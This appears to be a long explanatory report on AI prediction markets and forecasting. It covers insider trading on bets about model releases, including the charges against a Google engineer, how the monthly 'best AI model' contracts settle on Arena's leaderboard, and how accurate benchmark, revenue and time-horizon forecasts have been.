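The sums involved in bets on GPT-5.2 were much smaller. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Information found, from the trades displayed on the accounts' pages, that four of them made over $13,000 in total. The trades don't show what the account holders knew.

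A month earlier, a Polymarket trader using the name AlphaRaccoon had won about $150,000 by picking the exact day Google would launch Gemini 3.0. DeFi Rate's *A Google Insider?* says the bet came "before any public hints existed", which would make inside knowledge the obvious explanation. Gizmodo, however, reports that the bet was not nearly as lopsided as the account's later ones on search rankings. That would mean prices already favoured the right day, which would be surprising if the public had no hints.

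OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential company information to trade on outside prediction markets, Gizmodo reports. This is better evidence of misuse than any pattern in wallet data, because OpenAI could check what the employee had access to. But OpenAI did not name the employee, and the reported finding does not identify the contracts or the amounts, so the case can't be matched to the browser bets or to any particular price movement.

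### The charges against a Google engineer

On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that Spagnuolo was AlphaRaccoon. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, filed a civil case the same day. The case was the first of its kind against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

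The alleged scheme involved bets on Google's Year in Search, not on AI models. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Spagnuolo risked $2,754,092 between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. According to the passage of the complaint quoted in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026), he bet the full $2,754,092 on about 25 Year in Search outcomes. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor Sidley's summary of the two complaints mentions Gemini. A conviction would establish that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, but not that the Gemini bet relied on confidential information.

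The case is still useful for judging how insider trades affect prices, because the complaint lists stakes and average prices. These are the three largest bets it lists. Each was a bet that a named person would not be the most-searched person of the year. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Bet on No | Stake | Average price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori | $937,688 | 85 cents | about $165,000 |
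| Pope Leo XIV | $613,587 | 56 cents | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump | $509,149 | 90 cents | about $57,000 |

Traders thought these three outcomes more likely than not, although prosecutors describe the 25 outcomes as ones "that the market treated as unlikely". (The percentages in the complaint must be prices for No. If the Censori bet had been at 15 cents, it alone would have made $5.3 million.) Much of the money therefore pushed the prices of already likely outcomes closer to certainty.

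By contrast, the average price in the bet against Pope Leo was still only 56 cents after more than $600,000 of purchases, so plenty of other traders were willing to back him at around 44%. They had the money to do so, as people bet over $57 million on who would be the most-searched person (Shome, 2026, *Google Employee’s Near-Perfect Polymarket Bets End in Insider Trading Charges*).

The prices were an even poorer guide to the actual winner. *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that Spagnuolo saw in the internal data on November 27 that d4vd had overtaken Lamar, then bet on d4vd at implied odds barely above zero. Gizmodo reports that the bet on first place paid nearly 20 times the stake, which implies an average price of about five cents. If the allegations are true, someone who had seen the internal data was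 buying in the last week before the announcement, while the price still implied that d4vd had almost no chance.

Insiders have good reason to trade quietly, because any rise in the price before they finish buying reduces their profit. They can do so in a market with millions of dollars in it, but the April 23 contract on GPT-5.5 was so thin that a $10,000 order would have been conspicuous. Insiders in AI release contracts are therefore more likely to move the price than those in larger markets, but they have less to gain from trading.

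The charges are still allegations, as the prosecutors stress in their announcement. Google put Spagnuolo on leave, and Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* later described the defendant as a former Google engineer. It also reports that defence lawyers had told the judge about several defences they were considering.

### What companies, exchanges and the law forbid

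OpenAI bars employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, and its policy names prediction markets. Google called the alleged bets "a serious breach of our policies" in a statement published in Engadget's *Google employee accused of making $1 million from insider trading on Polymarket* (2026). Google added that the search data came from a tool available to all employees, so any of them could have placed the same bets. The Information found that more companies are extending their bans on trading shares with confidential information to cover prediction markets. Sidley notes that many policies still don't mention these markets.

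Exchanges have changed their position on insider trading. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". In March 2026 Polymarket adopted new rules meant to reduce insider trading. Kalshi says it bans the practice and has excluded a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California. According to Sidley, an unnamed leading platform said in June 2026 that it would make some users verify their employer before trading in markets with a higher risk of insider trading.

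Such checks are hard to enforce where people trade under pseudonyms. Users of X and Discord suspected AlphaRaccoon of working at Google months before the charges, but they did not know the trader's name. Investigators found the name Spagnuolo by tracing cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to AlphaRaccoon to a payment account, which he had allegedly opened with an Italian identity card.

It is less clear what US law forbids. Prosecutors in the Google case are using two legal theories, and each has a weakness that could matter for bets on AI launches.

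Wire fraud requires that the defendant took property, and confidential information does not always count as property. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. Chastain had traded on advance knowledge of which items the site would feature on its homepage. The court held that such information is property only if it has independent economic value to the business and its misuse causes commercial harm. In the Google complaint, prosecutors accordingly emphasize how much advertising revenue depends on keeping the Year in Search results secret. They could probably make a similar argument about the launch date of a major AI model, which competitors would like to know.

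Commodities fraud doesn't require property, but the CFTC's theory does require the contract to be a "swap", a type of financial contract it regulates. Whether a contract is a swap depends partly on whether the event has wider economic consequences. Sidley considers this harder to show for search rankings, which mainly affect Google's own revenue, than for the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, which could have moved oil prices. The Maduro example comes from a similar case against a US soldier, which a judge set for trial in December 2026, according to Law360's *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*.

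Courts and prosecutors have not settled which event contracts count as swaps. Prosecutors argued in October that the Maduro contracts "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). In November a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the exchange Novig are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*). Contracts on AI launches seem closer to the Maduro contracts than to sports contracts, because a strong new model can affect the share prices of competitors and chipmakers. That argument would be harder to make for a minor product update.

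### Would it be better to let insiders trade?

Supporters of insider trading argue that prediction markets exist to reveal information and that insiders have the most of it. Upshaw told Bloomberg that insider trading "just accelerates the truth". On this view, a ban protects gamblers but makes prices less informative for everyone who only reads them. The argument has some force for AI launches, because a few employees know the date and outsiders are mostly guessing.

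The insiders' profits, however, come from the people they trade against, who may respond by trading less. Suppose a contract is equally likely to settle Yes or No, and one trader in five knows which. The rest pick a side at random. If the answer is Yes, six in ten traders buy Yes: the two who know, and half of the other eight. If the answer is No, only four in ten do. Someone who sells a Yes share therefore has a 60% chance of paying out, and needs to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, someone who buys one from these traders can pay at most 40 cents without losing money on average. The insiders' trading has opened a 20-cent gap between the two prices, and anyone without inside knowledge loses an average of ten cents a share at either price.

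If only one trader in twenty is an insider, the gap is five cents. In both cases the public can learn from the trades, since each purchase of Yes is evidence for Yes. But a wide gap makes it expensive for ordinary traders to correct a bad price. It also makes Polymarket's displayed price less reliable, since the site may then show only the price of the last trade.

An employee who trades on a launch date also breaks a promise of confidentiality to their employer and may spoil an announcement that the company has spent money on. Employers object to exactly the incentive to divulge information that Coplan described.

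How much accuracy insiders add depends on when they trade, and in the known cases they mostly traded late. The suspicious browser wallets appeared in the 40 hours before the launch, and the GPT-5.2 bets were placed within about a week of that model's release. AlphaRaccoon placed its first search bets seven weeks before the results, but its early pick for first place was wrong. Prices just before a launch already tend to be accurate, though insiders may be part of the reason. A few more points of accuracy at that stage do little to help someone who needs months to prepare.

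Information would still reach the market if insider trading were banned. After a public leak, traders moved the GPT-5.5 price by 29 points in a week, and before GPT-5 they had Sam Altman's public hints. The case for tolerating insider trading on AI launches is therefore weak, because it would give the public a slightly more accurate price for a few days while harming other traders and the insider's employer.

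## What do the monthly "best AI model" markets predict?

The markets mostly predict that the leading company will stay in the lead. From August 2025 to October 2026, the previous month's winner won Polymarket's monthly market again in 12 of 14 cases. Both changes of leader followed a model launch, and in the weeks before each launch traders gave the eventual winner less than a 10% chance. The contracts define the "best" model as the one at the top of Arena's text leaderboard at a set hour, so the markets forecast which model users will prefer, which is only loosely related to what a model can do.

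These markets attract much more money than markets on release dates do. Polymarket reported about $202 million in trading over the 15 months, or about $13 million a month, while the twelve contracts on GPT-5's release date drew $6.6 million in total.

### How a contract settles

Arena converts its users' votes into scores, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that a voter prefers one model to the other:

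P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's score minus B's.

According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on November 24, 2026 with 1,539 points, ahead of Google's own Gemini 4 Argon with 1,528. An 11-point lead means that voters prefer Carbon's answer to Argon's only 51.6% of the time.

Polymarket's main contracts name a company, while Kalshi's name a model. These are their rules for December 2026.

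| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Contract names | A company | A model |
| Check on the last day | Noon Eastern Time | 10 am Eastern Time |
| Leaderboard column | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order | Score, number of votes, earlier release |
| If the top model has no contract | The company's contract still pays | Every listed contract settles No |

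A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that their margins of error lie wholly above its own. Several models usually share first place. The model with the highest score is always among them, and Kalshi breaks ties by score, so that model wins even if its lead is smaller than the margin of error. Ties don't count in Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a related contract on whether a company will rank first on any day before a deadline, so a company needs a clear lead.

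Polymarket has changed how it breaks ties. In August 2025, it ranked companies with tied scores alphabetically, so Anthropic would have beaten Google, and Google would have beaten xAI (Accrue, *Which company has best AI model end of August?*). The newer rules compare unrounded scores first, so alphabetical order should almost never matter (Struct, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*).

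Both exchanges use the leaderboard with "style control" off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes regardless of content. Arena's default view includes the adjustment, so a trader who simply opens the site sees the wrong ranking. The difference between the two views' scores can be as large as the leading model's lead. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) gives Carbon 1,528 points on November 22, 11 fewer than DeFi Rate's figure two days later. The lower figure probably comes from the default view. Polymarket ran a second market for November 2025 with style control on, but it drew only $924,000, against $7.5 million for the main one, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?*.

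Arena can also change the scores without any new model appearing, and with leads this small, even a slight change could decide a contract. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) warned that scores might "shift slightly" over the following month as Arena added older votes of this kind.

### Fifteen months of results

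DeFi Rate took these results and volumes from the two exchanges' own data feeds.

| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | Google | $7.5m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.29m |
| Sep 2025 | Google | $2.9m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.09m |
| Oct 2025 | Google | $4.7m | gemini-2.5-pro | $0.28m |
| Nov 2025 | Google | $7.5m | gemini-3-pro | $0.81m |
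| Dec 2025 | Google | $36.3m | gemini-3-pro | $0.47m |
| Jan 2026 | Google | $29.0m | gemini-3-pro | $1.54m |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5m | claude-opus-4-6 | $3.23m |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | $16.2m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.56m |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | $21.1m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $1.41m |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $11.9m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.90m |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3m | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $0.06m |
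| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2m | None listed | $1.69m |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3m | claude-opus-5-max | $0.16m |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2m | None listed | $0.25m |
| Oct 2026 | Google | $4.2m | None listed | $0.10m |

By November 24, people had traded another $1.95 million on the November markets, and Google was at 97.25% on Polymarket.

A contract can have high volume without traders putting much thought into who will win. Accrue's *which company has best ai model end of november* shows that the most heavily traded contract in Polymarket's November 2025 market, at $2.7 million, was on the French company Mistral, which had almost no chance of winning. The contract on Google, which won, drew $833,000. Much of the Mistral trading was probably people buying No at 99 cents or more for a small, nearly safe return.

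### Last month's winner as a forecast

A baseline forecast that named the previous month's winner was right 12 times out of 14 (86%), failing in February and October 2026. Two failures are too few to estimate precisely how often the winner changes, and the true chance of a change in any month could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

The baseline also quickly becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts. Picking the winner from two months earlier was right in 10 of 13 cases, from three months earlier in 8 of 12, and from six months earlier in only 2 of 9. Traders have also had trouble with long-range predictions. When Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on the best model of 2025, traders broadly agreed on ChatGPT, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets* (2025). They later gave xAI's Grok as much as a 35% chance, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at the end of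 the year.

The prices below allow only a rough test of whether traders beat the baseline, because they were recorded at varying times before each check and none is from the last day.

| Market | Price date | Days left | Price | Last monthly winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Jan 12 | 78 | Google 79%, Anthropic 3.6% | Google | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | May 17 | 44 | Anthropic 70%, Google 21% | Anthropic | Anthropic |
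| October 2026 | Sep 27 | 34 | Google 8% | Anthropic | Google |
| June 2026 | Jun 10 | 20 | Anthropic 91% | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Oct 13 | 18 | Google 70%, Anthropic 23% | Anthropic | Google |
| April 2026 | Apr 25 | 5 | Anthropic 90%, OpenAI 10% | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The two June prices come from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* and a list of contracts on Struct's *will gpt 5 be released on august 9*. They show traders growing more confident in the incumbent as the deadline approached, as they should when rivals have less time to launch something better.

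Traders clearly beat the baseline only on October 13, when they favoured Google although Anthropic had won in September. Google was already leading the leaderboard by then, so a slightly better rule, picking the current leader, would have chosen it too. Traders added estimates of the risk that the lead would change again, but six prices from four markets are too few to check whether those estimates were well calibrated.

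### Did prices move before the leaderboard did?

In the October 2026 market, most of the price movement came late. Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to the text leaderboard on September 25, where it took first place. Two days later, *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) reported that Google shares for October cost 8 cents. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, and it overtook Opus 5.5 by 1,525 points to 1,509. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that Google's price had reached 70% by October 13. Some of that rise may have come in the three days before Argon appeared, but that would still have been very little warning.

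The 8% price was a defensible forecast, even though the market resolved Yes and gave it a terrible Brier score of 0.85. Until then, the winning company had changed in one of 12 month-to-month transitions, which is also about 8%.

Argon also nearly changed the result of the September market. Polymarket checked the leaderboard at noon on September 30, and Anthropic won. Arena added Argon the same day, probably that afternoon. If it had appeared a few hours earlier, Google would have won September too, so even a price from the last morning can carry real risk.

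The March market provides the best evidence of whether traders foresaw February's change of leader. A January 12 copy of Polymarket's page *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* shows Anthropic at 3.6%, behind Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5 and won both the February and March markets. Octagon AI links a price spike in early February to that release. Traders therefore reacted within days of the launch, but had given Anthropic little chance three and a half weeks earlier.

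Traders who buy on news of a launch, before Arena has scored the model, can lose money. Orrery's *Will Google have the third best AI model* recorded OpenAI's price for April 2026 at 10% on April 25, just after it had risen by 4.2 points. Arena added GPT-5.5 two days later, but Anthropic still won the April market.

Google won the August 2025 market on August 31 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already months old, even though OpenAI had launched GPT-5 on August 7. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists people who had paid average prices between 16 and 52 cents for OpenAI shares that turned out to be worthless. These prices show that some traders thought OpenAI had at least an even chance of winning. The purchases are undated, so it's unclear whether the price fell before or after GPT-5 had a score.

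The winning model may not be its company's newest. Arena added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 10, 2026, but Kalshi's June contract paid out on a version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

### Why every Kalshi contract settled No

In July, September and October 2026, Kalshi's monthly market paid nothing to anyone who held a Yes share to the end, because each contract covers one model and the model that ranked first had no contract.

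This happened because some models joined the leaderboard shortly before the monthly check. Arena added two versions of Claude Opus 5 on July 27, four days before the July check, and Anthropic won that month on Polymarket. Opus 5 was almost certainly the unlisted winner, and Kalshi's August contract on one of the two versions paid out. The September winner was probably Claude Opus 5.5, which had joined the leaderboard five days before the check. Kalshi listed only three models for October, and the winner, a Gemini 4 model, was not among them. *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's rules for these contracts, allowed the exchange to add new ones at its discretion.

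If the Yes prices of all the listed models add up to 80 cents, traders are leaving about a 20% chance that an unlisted model wins. Scaling the prices up to total 100% will therefore overstate every listed model's chances. An unlisted model won in 3 of the 15 months, so 20% would have been about right.

Polymarket has smaller markets on named models, but these include an "Other" option for any model the exchange did not list at the start, as Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8?* shows. Traders in these markets can be very unsure which model will win even when they have little doubt about the company. On August 23, 2026, Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* had claude-opus-5-high at 53% and claude-opus-5-max at 45%, which are the same Anthropic model with different settings for how much it reasons before answering.

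The problem remains when a market names companies but its list is incomplete. Kalshi's market on which firm will lead LiveBench's coding ranking at the end of 2026 has contracts for nine companies, and all nine contracts will pay nothing if another firm wins. In August, Abacus.AI, which had no contract, had the fifth-placed model, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

### Is the top model the most capable one?

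The top model on Arena's text leaderboard often isn't the most capable one, because the leaderboard measures which answers people like, mostly in ordinary conversations. In mid-November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was among the top eight while the newer Opus 4.8 was 27th, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Their scores differed by only about 20 points, so voters preferred the older model roughly 53% of the time.

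The October market odds were a poor guide to the quality of OpenAI's technology. Argon was top on Arena for most of the month, and traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of winning. But Argon trailed OpenAI's model on the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations in subjects such as reasoning, science and coding. 字母榜's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports scores of 50 for Argon, 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

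The two rankings sometimes have the same leader. Opus 4.6 led both in February, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Carbon went to the top of the index with a score of 59 when Google launched it on October 28. Carbon was then available only to selected users, so the "best AI model" may be one that most people can't use. Arena's own rankings also differ. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, while Carbon was fourth and Argon eleventh.

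A second criticism is that some companies can test many variants of a model privately and choose which to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had done this on Arena, and counted 27 variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the luckiest variant will look about 10 points better than it is, nearly as much as Carbon's lead in November. Fresh votes after the launch would correct the inflated score, but the company would still have learned which style of answer voters prefer.

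Arena disputed parts of the analysis and replied that all companies could submit models for testing, so those that chose to submit fewer were not being treated unfairly. In a related case, Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 on the public leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to voters. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the version that Meta had released to the public, and tightened its policies.

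Researchers have also shown that people could manipulate the rankings by casting dishonest votes, and Arena has added defences. Betting gives people another reason to try, since a few points can decide a market with more than $20 million in trades.

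## How accurate are forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead?

People who forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 did fairly well. Their median forecasts on four widely used benchmarks missed by ten percentage points on average, in a year when the top scores rose by 40 points on average. They did worse at forecasting how much three leading AI companies would earn, predicting about half the actual amount. Forecasts for 2026 look even worse. An expert panel and a well-known individual forecaster both predicted how long a task AI could complete by the end of the year, and both predictions looked too low within weeks.

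### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The best evidence comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most of them came through AI Digest's X posts and newsletter, so they were neither a sample of AI researchers nor a group chosen for forecasting skill.

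Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the organisers, found that 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, like human extinction. Despite these views, respondents as a group did not overestimate progress on benchmarks. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

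The respondents forecast the best score that any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. The code supplied at the start scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a very good solution can score above 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python software projects, which the model has to fix by changing the code.
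- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72% of them.
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

The table compares the gain that the median respondent expected with the gain that occurred.

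| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 33 points | 25.9 points | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38 points | 38.7 points | 98% |

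A forecast of no change would have missed the four percentage scores by 40 points on average, and the respondents' average error was about a quarter of that. They underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated it on SWE-bench, so their errors show no clear bias in either direction.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 usable ranges contained the result, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench. That is almost perfect calibration, but the 684 ranges were checked against only five results, and most respondents did not give any ranges.

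### Two crowds in one median

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model. AI Digest put o3's score on FrontierMath at about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

Epoch AI reports that the early group's median forecast for FrontierMath was around 30% below the result and the later group's was around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's score of 24% had already beaten the early median. The median forecasts were therefore about 11% for the early group and 51% for the later one.

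Neither forecast was good. The early group expected a gain of about 9 points from 2%, less than a quarter of the actual gain. The later group expected a gain of about 27 points from 24%, but the remaining gain was 16.7. The combined median of 40% was close enough to look like the survey's best forecast only because a large underestimate and a smaller overestimate happened to balance.

Part of the later group's error came from mixing two measurements. The 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own tests, while the 40.7% result came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

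Epoch AI's analyst had also been too optimistic, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of both might score close to 75%. But models did not solve the problems in order of difficulty. They could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, but failed on some that looked easier.

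Forecasters on Metaculus made a larger error in the same direction. In early 2025, the 15 people answering *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. The result was below their lower quartile of 52%.

Metaculus looks much better on a yes-or-no question about the same benchmark. Around October 2025, its forecasters gave a 14% chance of Yes on *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* It resolved No, which gives that forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.02. But the 15 people who expected 65.7% would also have scored well. Their upper quartile was 78.5%, so they gave less than a 25% chance to anything above 85%, for a Brier score of at most 0.06. Forecasters look more accurate when the threshold is far from the result, as they do when a release deadline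 is distant.

The table below reworks the forecasts with starting scores that were more up to date.

| Benchmark | Updated start | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% (o3) | 16 points | 16.7 points | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% (o3, best of five attempts) | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 177% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% (best single attempt) | 26 points | 18.9 points | 138% |
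| Cybench | 45% (o1) | 17 points | 37 points | 46% |

SWE-bench has two rows because the survey counted only single attempts, which excluded o3's 71.7%. Respondents who had seen that score still knew that 62% understated what the best models could do. By either measure, they overestimated the remaining progress by more than the original 127% suggests.

People who answered after o3 was announced also had an advantage on the leaderboard. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, came 41st overall but 8th among those who answered before the announcement. So 33 of the 40 people ahead of him (83%) had answered after it, although later respondents made up only two thirds of the field. In a survey that stays open for seven weeks, some of what looks like skill comes from answering later.

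### Why Cybench went faster and SWE-bench slower

Half of the Cybench error may have come from an outdated score in the survey. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's o1 model and measured 45%. If respondents had raised their forecasts by the same 10 points, the median would have been 72% and the error would have fallen from 20 points to 10.

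Epoch AI found two other likely reasons in the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents judged by how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies not to publicize high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The concern was reasonable, because the question was about the best *published* score, which depends on both what models can do and what companies choose to publish. In this case, Anthropic did publish, reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of 39 tasks. Its version of the test left out one of the 40 tasks.

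Respondents gave three good reasons for expecting fast progress on SWE-bench: coding suits models trained to reason step by step, companies work hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and scores on other benchmarks had often climbed quickly once they passed the middle of the scale. Epoch AI agrees with all three and finds it "slightly puzzling" that the score stopped at 80.9%.

Part of the explanation is probably that the last problems are much harder to solve than the earlier ones. Together, all the models that Epoch AI had tested had solved 87% of the problems at least once. The median forecast of 88% therefore required a single model, with one attempt per problem, to do slightly better than all of them combined. Flawed questions further lower the achievable score, though analyses suggest they make up only 5% to 10% of the test.

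Other forecasts show the same difficulty near the top of the scale. Small groups on Metaculus expected a model to reach 75% in July 2025 (*When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench*, 2024) and 90% in September 2025 (*When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)*, 2024). The forecast for 75% was about right, but no model had reached 90% by the end of the year. The scenario in *AI 2027* included a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score early that month was about 75%, according to Aaron Staley's comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

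Larger groups were not more accurate on SWE-bench Verified. In December 2024, five people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* had a median of 79.8%, only about one point too low, though this could easily be luck. The forecast from the survey's 378 answers was 88%. The least accurate group was the ten people who answered a Harvard student group's copy of the question on Metaculus (2025) in February 2025. Their median was 94.2%, and even their lower quartile, 90.5%, was nearly ten points above the result. Late in the year, play-money traders on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gave a 59% chance to the correct range of 75–85%, but 36% to something higher.

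### The revenue miss

The survey's respondents did worst on revenue. They forecast the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecast ranges should have had an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 58% of them did.

About 40% of the shortfall came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers gave total revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI estimates that the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the later figure. The rest of the shortfall arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

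This calculation assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they were given by a growth rate. Ajeya Cotra (2026), an AI researcher who came third in the survey, concluded that she must have done this, using a rate she thought plausible, when she forecast $17 billion. She had first suspected that she had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the whole year, so confusion between the two was probably not the main problem.

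By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on AI's effects on the world than on benchmarks.

### Time horizons in 2026

With several benchmarks near their ceilings, forecasters for 2026 gave more attention to the time horizon, a measure with no fixed maximum from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which for a task that takes a person time t can be written as

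P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b), which can be far shorter. At the end of 2025 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

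Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

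On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In 18 days, 84% of the gain that experts expected by the end of December had occurred, and the measure had passed the public's forecast.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied that horizons would double about every seven months. That was roughly the rate since 2019, but horizons had more recently been doubling about every four months, which would have given more than six hours by the end of 2026. The experts expected an even sharper slowdown after that. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implied that each doubling after 2026 would take two to three years. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

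On January 14, 2026, Cotra expected the longest 50% horizon reported by the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might have been faster. About five weeks later, on February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, the increase was more than half of the growth she had forecast for the year.

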